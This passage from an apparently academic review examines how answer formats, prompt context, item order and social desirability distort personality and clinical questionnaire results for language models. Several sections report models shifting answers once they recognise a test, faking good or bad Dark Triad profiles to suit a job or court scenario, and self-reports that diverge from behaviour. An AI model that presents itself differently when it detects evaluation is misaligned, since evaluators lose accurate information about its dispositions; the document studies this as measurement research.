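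More scale points did not clearly improve the ratings. For sentiment, three-point scales agreed least with human raters, with correlations of .87 to .90, compared to as high as .95 for other scales. For political leaning, agreement with the dataset's labels fell as whole-number scales grew from 3 to 21 points, but those labels described the news outlet rather than the sentence.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested larger changes of format. They gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 360 questions about short stories, such as which of two children is bad at maths. They posed the questions as multiple choice, as statements to rate and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased model with multiple choice and the least biased with open questions. Half of the stories did not contain the answer.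 People often choose the midpoint of a rating scale to express neutrality, but when rating statements about these stories, the models tended to agree or disagree, and their stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers cancelled out in the average. Strong disagreement may also have been a way of rejecting an unsupported statement.

The length of the scale affected the models' ratings of story characters more than its direction did. Merzlyakova and colleagues report that models gave the neutral answer less often on longer scales, but random answering could also produce this, since a random answer hits the midpoint of a five-point scale 20% of the time and that of a nine-point scale only 11%. In another part of the study, which used 158 survey questions about gender, the ranking of the models by similarity to human opinion also reversed between formats.

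### Four remedies

Researchers can ask each question with the options in both orders and average the answers. This removes most of a preference for the first or last option, but not a preference for the middle, because "C" is third on a five-point scale in either order. Shuffling the options completely, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would address that preference too, but the scale would no longer be in order. Averaging can also make a meaningless answer look moderate, because a model that always chooses A gets a 1 in one order and a 5 in the other, for a mean of 3. The near-equal probabilities in the census study show that this happens in practice.

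A version that needs less computation uses each order for half of the answers. The effect of order then largely averages out of the mean, but it increases the variance. On a scale from 1 to 5, two orders whose means differ by 0.8 points add (0.8 / 2)² = 0.16 to the variance, so a group of simulated respondents looks more diverse than it is.

A researcher can also reverse the labels within a single questionnaire, on half of the forward-keyed items and half of the reverse-keyed items. If the researcher instead reverses the labels on exactly the reverse-keyed items, the letter preference shifts every recoded score in the same direction, and the mean becomes θ + *b*<sub>order</sub>. The experiments above reversed whole questionnaires or whole samples, so they support this design only indirectly.

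Reading token probabilities removes the randomness of sampling and shows how close the decision was, but it does not remove a preference for certain letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such a preference in these probabilities, and the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured persisted both with this method and with reversed options. The usual step of rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 100% can also hide a refusal. If the five letters together have a probability of 2% and most of the rest goes to "As an AI", the rescaled numbers still look like a complete answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and Rupprecht and colleagues both cite evidence that the most probable first token does not always match the answer a model writes out.

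The most radical remedy is to remove the answer options and let the model answer in its own words. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the Big Five Inventory as open questions and had another language model score the replies. They report that their tests support the method's reliability and validity. However, the scoring model still has to rate text on a numerical scale, and Jo and colleagues found shifts of a tenth of the scale in that task.

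Semantic-similarity mapping avoids that by replacing the scoring model with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher writes one statement for each scale point, and the program measures how similar the reply is to each. These similarities differ very little. For a reply beginning "Maybe. It depends", they ranged from .812 to .895. The program therefore stretches them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and turns the stretched values *ŝ* into weights:

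$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\hat s_j/T}}$$

The rating is the weighted mean of the scale points, rounded to a whole number. In this example, the midpoint had a stretched value of 1 and the next-highest point had .31. With *T* set to 0.2, the midpoint gets about 31 times as much weight as that point, although their original similarities differed by less than .06.

On 69 test replies with a known correct rating, Vera Pichardo found that the method was exactly right in 65–67% of cases and within one point in 91%. When asked to rate replies directly, Claude was exactly right in 87% of cases and GPT-4o in 83%. The direct ratings also had a much smaller error variance (0.21 against 0.87), which Vera Pichardo treats as a sign of bias. She values the method's independence, since the model that writes the reply no longer rates it. But smaller errors normally make a measurement better,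 even if the direct ratings also leaned in one direction.

The method removes letters and positions from the answer, but not a tendency to write flattering things about oneself. The prompt in this study also still described the two ends of the scale. Because of the stretching, every reply gets a rating, even one saying that an AI system does not go to parties. Maier and colleagues, who proposed the method, had reproduced the distribution of human answers in 57 surveys about personal care products. That is encouraging for market research, but a personality test would need its own statements and validation.

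### Whether "agree a little" means the same for a model

Even with every order effect gone, a model might use the labels differently from people. Psychometricians describe this with thresholds. In the graded response model, the probability of choosing point *k* or higher is

$$P(X \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\theta - \tau_k)}}$$

where λ is how sharply the answer depends on the trait and the threshold τ<sub>k</sub> is the trait level at which this probability reaches one half. Suppose that for people the threshold for "agree a little" is 0.5 and the one for "agree strongly" is 1.5. A person at 2 will probably agree strongly. If a model's threshold for "agree strongly" is 3, the same trait level will probably produce "agree a little", and its score will be too low.

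Nothing above justifies assuming that models and people have the same thresholds, and some evidence suggests they may not. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the models that answered as Lithuanian employees chose the midpoint far more often than real employees did, and the ends of the scale far less often. If the underlying leanings follow a normal curve centred on the midpoint, the people's outer thresholds are 1.10 standard deviations from the centre and the ones around the midpoint are 0.27. For the models, the distances are 2.17 and 0.50. We can't tell from these frequencies whether the models' thresholds are about twice as far out, or the thresholds are identical and the models' leanings vary about half as much. The second explanation is plausible because the models knew so little about each employee.

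To estimate the thresholds, researchers would need both people and models that vary in the trait, and repeated runs of one model do not provide that variation. They would also need a way to put people and models on a common scale. They could use a few items already known to work the same way for both, but they cannot identify such items from the answers alone if all the items are biased in the same direction. Researchers could instead have people and models rate the same fictional characters on the same answer scale, a technique called anchoring vignettes. If a model chooses "agree a little" for characters whom people call strongly extraverted, its answers about itself need a similar correction, provided that it uses the labels the same way for itself as for others.

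Some options may be chosen too rarely to locate their thresholds with any precision. If 300 simulated respondents choose the two ends of the scale a combined 3% of the time, each end gets only four or five answers per item. The researchers would also have to repeat every estimate with the options reversed. A threshold that moves when the order changes reflects the layout of the form, and using it to correct a model's score would carry the order effect into the corrected score.

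## How the surrounding prompt changes the answers

Psychologists try to give every respondent the same instructions and items in the same order, because people's answers depend on what came before. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from September 1997 in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68% when respondents were asked about him first and 60% when they were asked about him second.

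No such standard exists for models, and the text around an item affects their answers more than it affects people's. A model computes each answer from all the preceding text, including the instruction, any persona, the earlier items and its own earlier answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt and the model's weights together are therefore both the instrument and the respondent.

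One study measured how much equivalent prompts change a model's answers to the Big Five Inventory. Thirteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answered as five personas. The researchers wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the answer symbols (1–5 or a–e, for example), and tried all 625 combinations for every item and persona. Depending on the model, two prompts with the same meaning gave distributions of answers that were on average 0.5 to 1.05 points apart on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item did. For many items, these changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did. This may be partly because the personas came from a general collection and may contain little information about personality.

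### One item or twenty at a time

These changes had no particular direction. In 2024, researchers found one that did, and it resembled social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items. Each batch went into a fresh context. These are GPT-4's mean scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

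| Trait | 1 item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction most people prefer, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. The other models' scores moved the same way. Going from 1 to 10 items at a time shifted scores by 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

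Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise the test and adjust their answers. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted less, did so 45% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five survey, a single item produced about the same shift as a batch of five.

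The single-item answers in the table may instead be the distorted ones, and the larger batches may show how GPT-4 describes itself when the prompt makes the task clear. With one item at a time, all of its scores lie within 0.64 points of the midpoint, which is where scores end up when the answers depend little on what the items say. An isolated statement such as "Worry about things" does little to show what the question is for. Nineteen more statements, or a sentence naming the survey, make that clear.

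### Health questionnaires and newer models

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) gives this second reading some support. O'Malley asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, to answer questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as a random member of the public. Each model answered each questionnaire a hundred times with each item presented separately and a hundred times with all the items together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were significantly healthier when the items were presented together. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when the items were together.

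When the models answered each item in isolation, their scores were much less healthy than the human averages. On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, they averaged between 13.0 and 15.8 with isolated items and between 7.6 and 10.1 with the full set. The German general population averages about 3, and 10 is the usual threshold for moderate anxiety. On the lifestyle questionnaire, where higher is healthier, the models' scores rose from 60–64 with isolated items to 71–75 with the full set, and the published human average is 73.9. All 14 significant shifts towards health brought the scores closer to the human average. O'Malley uses these averages only as a rough guide, because they come from particular samples and the prompt specified no age or country. Still, if the task is to answer as an ordinary person, a shift towards typical human answers is hard to call a bias.

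O'Malley also concedes that the two conditions differ in other ways besides whether the model can recognise the test. The full questionnaire is a longer prompt, its clinical vocabulary may lead to a different style of answer, and its mixture of items may balance the mood of the text. A better experiment would hide the items among neutral ones in a prompt of the same length, or change only whether the prompt reveals its purpose.

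Newer models react differently to seeing a complete questionnaire. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) spoke to ChatGPT (GPT-5-class models), Grok 4 and Gemini 3 as a therapist speaks to a client, then gave them clinical questionnaires. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client. In its extended thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 12 on the GAD-7 when the items came one by one and 0 when it saw all seven at once. On a questionnaire about worry, its score fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. ChatGPT and Grok often identified the complete questionnaires by name. Gemini continued to report symptoms even after identifying them, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's anxiety score rose from 15 to 19.

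The therapist's manner mattered at least as much. In later sessions, where the GAD-7 items came one at a time, scores were moderate or severe 80% of the time with a warm style and 96% of the time with a cognitive-therapy style, but never with a neutral or professionally distant style. A general bias toward healthy-looking answers would not produce this pattern. The models seem to give answers that suit the situation, and a therapy client is expected to have problems. The desirable answers on personality tests may have the same explanation, because a helpful assistant is expected to be kind and calm.

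### Why reversed items do not remove the bias

Reverse-keyed items do not cancel a wish to look good, because a respondent who wants to seem kind agrees with "I am kind" and disagrees with "I am cruel", as a kind one would. In the model that Meyer and colleagues used to separate trait from response bias, a shift of *d* points towards the desirable end changes the expected answer to item *j* from

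$$m + k_j(\theta - m) + b \qquad\text{to}\qquad m + k_j(\theta + d - m) + b$$

The keying *k* multiplies *d* just as it multiplies θ, so the estimated trait is θ + *d* however the researcher balances the items.

Surprisingly, reverse-coding changed the shift in GPT-4. Salecha and colleagues found an average shift of 0.37 points when every item was reverse-keyed and 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed. A tendency to agree cannot be the whole explanation, because agreeing more with reverse-keyed items would have made GPT-4 look less agreeable and less conscientious. If desirability and a tendency to agree were the only causes, the standard mixture of items should have produced a shift between those two. Instead, it produced a larger shift than either, about 0.8 points. The reversed items contained negations, so GPT-4 may have handled them less well.

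### Choosing between equally desirable statements

One remedy for respondents who prefer whichever answer looks better is forced choice, which offers two answers that look equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* describes a Big Five questionnaire with 30 such pairs. The two statements in each pair concern different traits, for example "Am the life of the party" (extraversion) and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (openness). The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement is the more accurate description, and by how much.

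To match the statements on desirability, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each one from 1 to 9. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with people's. An optimisation program then paired the statements, and the two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points.

Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered as 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression, which psychologists call instructed faking. The models responded to the same 60 statements in two formats, forced choice and a Likert scale on which they rated each statement separately. On the Likert scale, the instruction to impress shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45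 shifts were statistically significant. With forced choice, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

Forced choice lost some accuracy in recovering the invented people's traits. For most models, its estimates correlated with the assigned levels at .50 or more, but the correlations were often stronger with the Likert scale. The comparison is slightly unfair because forced choice collected 30 answers and the Likert scale collected 60.

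A more serious problem is that forced-choice scores are hard to compare between respondents. One person may be well above average on all five traits, counting emotional stability instead of neuroticism, and another well below average on all five. Neither has a reason to prefer one statement in a pair to the other, so both choose "about the same" throughout and get identical scores. With simple scoring, each pair distributes a fixed number of points, so every respondent's five scores add up to the same total. Such scores, called ipsative, can show that a respondent is more open than extraverted, but not that one respondent is more open than another.

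The study tries to avoid this with a statistical model of the choice. For a pair of desirable statements, with the left one measuring trait *s* and the right one trait *t*, the preference for the right one depends on

$$\eta = \frac{a_R\,\theta_t - a_L\,\theta_s}{\sqrt 2}$$

where each *a* is how strongly the statement reflects its trait. In principle this puts all respondents on a common scale. But suppose that a respondent raises every trait by the same amount δ in order to impress. Then η changes by only (*a*<sub>R</sub> − *a*<sub>L</sub>)δ/√2, which is zero if the two statements reflect their traits equally well. The same holds for pairs of undesirable statements, and all 30 pairs are of one kind or the other, because matching on desirability makes them so.

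The forced-choice questionnaire can therefore barely detect that a respondent is better on every trait, whether this is pretence or the truth. This accounts for part of the reduction in bias. The recovery figures do not rule out this limitation. Given how strongly the traits correlated in the population from which the study drew its invented people, even an error-free measure of only the differences among each person's own traits would correlate at about .74 with the assigned levels. Forced choice is useful for finding out which traits stand out within one model's profile, but much less suited to finding out whether a model is more agreeable than people.

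### Telling a model to look good or bad

Models can also be instructed to fake undesirable traits, much as a defendant might exaggerate a disorder to avoid prison. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested faking in both directions on the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each answered about 1,000 multiple-choice questions per trait on how to act in everyday situations. The score was the share of answers that expressed the trait.

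In the baseline, the prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts only described a situation and left the model to work out what would help:

| | Job | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Looking good helps | a post at a psychological treatment centre | a review of readiness for release |
| Looking bad might help | a senior post cutting costs at employees' expense | an assessment of criminal responsibility |

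When applying to the treatment centre, most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. All seven lowered their psychopathy scores, though several of these were already near zero. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores generally rose for the post that involved harming employees. The court settings had smaller and less consistent effects. In every setting where looking bad might have helped, psychopathy scores rose in some models and fell in others.

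Popa and colleagues then explicitly told the models to project a ruthless profile for the senior post. Most models' scores on Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. An instruction to feign serious impairment in court had smaller effects, and between 37% and 61% of GPT-4.1's answers in that condition were missing or filtered. Obeying an order to sound ruthless is ordinary role-play, so the large increases mainly show that low-scoring models can also give the high-scoring answers. The smaller shifts are more relevant to testing, because a model can infer from a job description which character is wanted without being told to fake. A low psychopathy score from a prompt that mentions an evaluation may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

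### Item order and the memory of earlier answers

When a model can see its earlier answers, the order of the items affects how it responds. In the PERSIST experiments, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They used 250 random item orders, set the temperature to zero and kept the earlier answers in view. Larger models' answers varied less, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a given item had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points across the orders.

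The variation that Tosato and colleagues report does not justify their conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, because people vary too. In a study by Chidichimo and colleagues, people gave the same answer to a repeated item only 73% of the time. If the other 27% of answers moved by one point on a five-point scale, the standard deviation of a person's answer to one item is about 0.37. A trait score also averages over several items. If eight items vary independently by 0.3 points each, their mean varies by 0.3/√8 ≈ 0.11. But when the prompt includes the earlier answers, the items may move together, and if all eight do, their mean varies by the full 0.3.

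PERSIST also compared tests with and without a memory of earlier answers. It used 100 paraphrases of each item instead of changing the item order, since order cannot affect a model that sees each item in a fresh context. Memory made the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. In a separate comparison at temperature 0.6, letting models reason before answering usually made their answers more variable, apparently because each new chain of reasoning can reach a different conclusion.

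Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *CAPE* that memory of earlier answers improved consistency in most of their seven models. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer under three wordings of the answer options on only 12% of 120 items without memory, but on 70% with it. Memory also changed the scores themselves, especially for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so it did more than reduce measurement noise. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B relied heavily on their earlier answers and were also sensitive to question order, so a consistent profile from either model may mostly reflect its first few answers.

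Kang's audit tests how the order of just two questions changes a model's answers. It covers only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from real surveys. Kang had the model give each possible answer to the first question, then recorded the probabilities of its answers to the second. Where the options were lettered A and B, Kang averaged the results over both ways of assigning the letters. In 12 of the 18 pairs, the order changed the probability of an answer by more than 30 percentage points, compared with 7 or 8 points in the Gallup poll.

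The effects are large because the model's probabilities were almost never split between the two answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities Kang read were above 99% for one answer. When a preceding question influences a group of people, only those who were close to changing their minds do so, and the average moves a little. A single model that gives near-certain answers either keeps the same answer or switches completely to the other.

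Across 72 datasets of human answers, the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was almost the same in both orders. In the Gallup poll, it was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. For Qwen3-4B, the two shares differed by more than two percentage points in 13 of the 18 pairs. Kang warns against inferring a mechanism from this, because swapping the letters A and B alone changed whether the shares matched for four pairs. Still, the result means that averaging a model's answers over both orders is not the same as surveying a population.

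### Whether a desirable answer is an error

In people, social desirability bias is a gap between what respondents say and what is true of them. A model trained to be considerate may really be considerate, so a desirable score alone is not evidence of bias.

It is also not enough to show that the desirable answers come from training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models and about 500 people per experiment judged short descriptions of job applicants, tenants and others, in which details such as gender and religion varied at random. Social scientists use such descriptions because they hide the purpose of the study, which reduces the pressure to give acceptable answers. People rated Muslims and the unemployed as less welcome. The assistants tended to favour marginalised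 groups, and this tendency was weaker in the models without assistant training.

The method that makes people more candid thus did not make models more candid. Weeber and colleagues found that biases against marginalised groups persisted in less explicit tasks, which suggests that the favourable judgements do not describe the model's conduct in general. They still describe part of it, because a model that rates applicants favourably when it sees their gender would presumably do the same if an employer used it to screen them. The training seems to have produced a real disposition that depends on how openly the prompt mentions the group.

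On a personality questionnaire, a model might describe itself as calm when the prompt sets up a job interview and anxious when it sets up a therapy session. At least one of these answers does not hold for the model everywhere, but both could be right about how it talks in each setting. To call either answer an error, a researcher would need to show that the model's conduct stays the same while its answers change.

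A sharper test would use statements that are desirable but false of the model. "Complete tasks successfully" got the highest possible desirability rating in the forced-choice study, so a researcher could give this item to a model that often abandons long tasks. If the model denied the fault, that would suggest a trained self-presentation rather than an accurate self-description. GPT-5's scores in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* hint weakly that newer models do not simply choose whatever sounds best. GPT-5 scored well to the desirable side of the human average on four of the Big Five traits, but its extraversion score of 3.10 was slightly below the human mean of 3.18. People generally like extraversion too, so a model that chose the best-sounding answers should have scored higher on it.

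Researchers could also make the desirable answer a disadvantage, as Popa and colleagues did with the job that rewarded ruthlessness. A model that describes a settled disposition should give the same answers there as elsewhere, but most of their seven models did not. This is evidence against reading a single score as a fixed trait, but it doesn't show whether the models would also have acted more ruthlessly in the job. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour, which is a reason not to assume they would.

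## Whether the human factor structure reappears

Averaging a dozen answers into an extraversion score makes sense only if the answers vary together, as they do in people. When psychologists factor-analyse people's answers to the 60 items of the BFI-2, they find five factors, one per trait, with twelve items loading mainly on each. Forward-keyed items load positively on their trait's factor and reverse-keyed items load negatively, because people who call themselves outgoing tend to deny being quiet. An item's loadings on the other four factors are mostly close to zero.

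The pattern is this neat partly because the test's developers could remove items that loaded on several factors. But removing items can sharpen the pattern only if people's answers already contain it. If respondents differed mainly in response bias, nearly every item would load on one large factor with the same sign, regardless of which trait it measures or whether it is reverse-keyed.

### One item in people and in GPT-4

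The item about being inventive, which Sühr and colleagues use as their example in *Position*, loads much less on openness in a hundred runs of GPT-4 than in people. These are its loadings on all five traits:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .60 | .04 | .09 | −.03 | .22 |
| GPT-4 | .25 | −.21 | −.11 | −.03 | .24 |

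Openness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's. In people, the item is a much better sign of openness than of any other factor, while in GPT-4 it is about as good a sign of neuroticism as of openness. All five factors together account for 42% of the variation in people's answers and 18% in GPT-4's.

Even the 6% may be due to chance. Without the 18 items that GPT-4 answered identically in every run, Sühr and colleagues had 42 items and 100 runs to analyse. If all the answers to those 42 items had been random numbers, five factors would still have accounted for roughly 26% of the variance, with a typical loading of about .23. These figures follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard approximation for random data. A loading of .25 is therefore no evidence of even a weak openness factor in GPT-4's runs.

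The dropped items are also the ones on which GPT-4's answers varied least, so the factor analysis used only items on which its answers varied between runs. Repeated runs would not reproduce the human structure even if the model had a perfectly definite personality.

### A hundred personas

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues got around this by having each model play different people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered the BFI-2 as 100 characters from a public collection of dialogues. A few short statements described each character, for example as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day. The models answered once with each item in a fresh context and once with all items in a shared context. In another condition, the researchers used no personas, but set the first answer to one of the five options and let the model answer the rest. They also tried using neither personas nor a set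 first answer, but then too few answers varied for a factor analysis.

No model produced the five blocks in any condition. When GPT-4 played personas, its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items loaded somewhat in opposite directions, but the other two models' items hardly did. When the first answer was fixed, GPT-4's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were less clearly separated, and Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five.

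Sühr and colleagues then imposed the human factor structure on the persona data and measured how badly it fitted, using the indices from the invariance tests. They required a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06.

| | Alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, shared context | .94 | .49 | .32 | .39 |
| Llama 2, fresh contexts | .85 | .47 | .29 | .20 |
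| GPT-3.5, shared context | .72 | .74 | .36 | .10 |
| GPT-3.5, fresh contexts | .70 | .51 | .24 | .13 |
| GPT-4, shared context | .92 | .78 | .58 | .12 |
| GPT-4, fresh contexts | .90 | .74 | .53 | .12 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 | .07 |

People miss the cutoffs too, so missing them is not what sets the models apart. The comparison with the human row is more informative. One trait at a time, GPT-4 did about as well as people in a shared context, so its extraversion answers hung together roughly as human ones do. It fell behind when the analysis also had to keep the five traits apart. (The human figures for all five traits come from a different test, the 50-item IPIP one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

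A high alpha is no substitute for factor analysis. In a shared context, Llama 2's answers had an alpha of .94, higher than people's, but a single factor per trait fitted them very badly, with an average RMSEA of .65.

Sühr and colleagues also split each trait into three parts, for example extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy. This raised the CFI to .90 in people but lowered it from .78 to .55 in GPT-4. The drop is weak evidence that GPT-4's factor structure differs from people's, because the analysis of the models' answers forced the three parts to be uncorrelated. The fit may have dropped only because GPT-4 made its sociable characters energetic as well. Stronger evidence came when the researchers added a factor for acquiescence, as the BFI-2's developers had done to get a good fit in people, and the software could not find a solution for any of the models.

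Two features of the experiment made it harder for the models to reproduce the human factor structure. The five-trait analysis has to account for 1,770 correlations between items, and fit to that many usually looks worse with as few as 100 respondents. The personas also gave little information about personality. Even a human reader could not guess much about someone's neuroticism from knowing that she is a vegan who works in marketing. If a model has to invent most of a character anew for each item, its answers will be inconsistent with each other, even if it has learned well how the traits show in real people.

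*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) goes further and questions whether such a sensitive method suits simulated personalities at all, because personality tests often fail it when researchers compare human populations. This is a fair objection to treating the cutoffs as decisive, but it doesn't rule out comparing models with people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, reports that models' answers to value questionnaires also correlate in ways that contradict the theory behind the questionnaires.

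### Differences between 244 models

None of this shows how models differ from one another when they answer as themselves. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

Among people, extraversion scores on the Mini-IPIP correlate at .75 over a year, so about three quarters of the variance comes from lasting differences between respondents. Differences between models account for only 3% of the variance in the models' scores. If the rest were all noise, a single score from each of two models would rank them correctly only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the remaining variance may instead be a pattern that all models share, such as scoring lower on neuroticism than on agreeableness. Comparisons between models would then be more reliable, but the differences would still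 be small.

Models can have nearly the same average on each trait and still be easy to recognise from details of their answers. Shao and colleagues found that a classifier could tell nine models apart about 84% of the time, but a classifier can use any peculiarity in any of 157 answers, including which ones are missing.

The five traits did not stay separate either. Four of them merged into one, with correlations of at least .92 across the panel of models, so any one of the four scores predicted at least 85% of the variance in each of the others. In people, meta-analyses report correlations of around .1 to .3 between different Big Five traits, so a person's agreeableness is only a weak predictor of their conscientiousness.

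A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that every model aims at the same ideal profile, with a score of *d<sub>t</sub>* on trait *t*, but that models differ in how strongly their answers follow it. Call this strength *s<sub>m</sub>*, from 0 for a model that ignores the items to 1 for one that follows the ideal completely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores are

$$\text{score}_{mt} = 3 + s_m\,(d_t - 3)$$

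If the ideal is 4.5 on agreeableness and 4 on extraversion, a model with *s* = 0.2 scores 3.3 and 3.2, and one with *s* = 1 scores 4.5 and 4. The two traits correlate perfectly across models because the models differ only in *s*, which is how strongly they respond to what the items mean. No model is more agreeable than another in any interesting sense.

Two results fit this account. Zierahn and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored systematically closer to the socially desirable end of the scales than their base versions. In the panel of 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, the trait estimates of open models clustered near the midpoint. Including both base and tuned models in one panel would by itself make scores on the desirable traits correlate. But this is unlikely to be the whole cause. With equal numbers of each, the gap between the two groups would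 have to be almost seven times the spread within them to produce a correlation of .92.

If models from one family gave nearly the same answers, the sample would be closer to 49 respondents than to 244, far fewer than psychologists would want for a factor analysis. A sample that small would make it harder to rule out a second or third dimension on which the models differ slightly. It would cast less doubt on the finding that the five human factors do not appear, since correlations of .92 make four separate traits unlikely.

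### Personas that do fall into five blocks

The cleanest contrary result comes from de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and a short description, such as a quiet software engineer who loves puzzles. A later version of GPT-4 then rated each of them on the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with two items per trait. It did so ten times, with the items in random order, and the researchers averaged the ratings. These are the loadings:

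| Item | Trait | Loading on it | Largest other loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| is outgoing, sociable | extraversion | .97 | −.04 |
| is reserved | extraversion | −.97 | −.05 |
| is generally trusting | agreeableness | .85 | .10 |
| tends to find fault with others | agreeableness | −.89 | .09 |
| does a thorough job | conscientiousness | .88 | −.15 |
| tends to be lazy | conscientiousness | −.93 | −.11 |
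| gets nervous easily | neuroticism | .96 | .15 |
| is relaxed, handles stress well | neuroticism | −.84 | .21 |
| has an active imagination | openness | .94 | −.10 |
| has few artistic interests | openness | −.96 | −.12 |

This pattern matches the one found in people, including the signs, but is stronger. However, the test was easier than Sühr and colleagues' because the descriptions often mentioned character, averaging removed most of the noise, and GPT-4 saw all ten items at once. Each trait also had only two items, and most pairs were near-opposites in meaning, so a respondent that merely understands that reserved people are not outgoing will produce an extraversion factor. The conscientiousness factor is based on very little variation, because almost everyone GPT-4 invented was diligent. The average rating for "does a thorough job" was 4.89 out of 5.

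How the traits relate to each other is harder to get right, since word meanings alone do not settle it. The 2,000 characters also got ratings for sensation seeking and the Dark Triad, and de Winter and colleagues compared the correlations with published ones:

| Correlation between | GPT-4's characters | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and sensation seeking | .59 | .31 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −.72 | −.43 |
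| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −.26 | .21 |
| Neuroticism and openness | .29 | −.12 |
| Extraversion and psychopathy | .50 | .01 |

Some relationships have the right sign but are too strong, and others are wrong. When the prompt asked for film characters, and GPT-4 produced ones like Indiana Jones, the five factors became even clearer, but the correlations between traits changed. The correlations therefore depend at least partly on which characters GPT-4 chooses. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the simulated correlations might be purer than human ones, because response styles distort what people report about themselves, but there is no obvious reason to call the correlations from one set of characters purer than those from another.

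Memorisation is another worry, since the BFI-10 is widely available online. De Winter and colleagues reply that GPT-4 cannot have memorised the correlations between questionnaires, because it answered each one in a separate prompt. This rules out copying memorised answers, but GPT-4 could still have relied on stereotypes, such as the daring extravert who cares little for others, which might explain the correlation of .50 between extraversion and psychopathy.

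### Eighteen models and two questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case for the tests in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They combined 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five versions of the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models. Every respondent answered the IPIP-NEO-300, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales on related subjects such as aggression and creativity, with each item presented in a fresh context.

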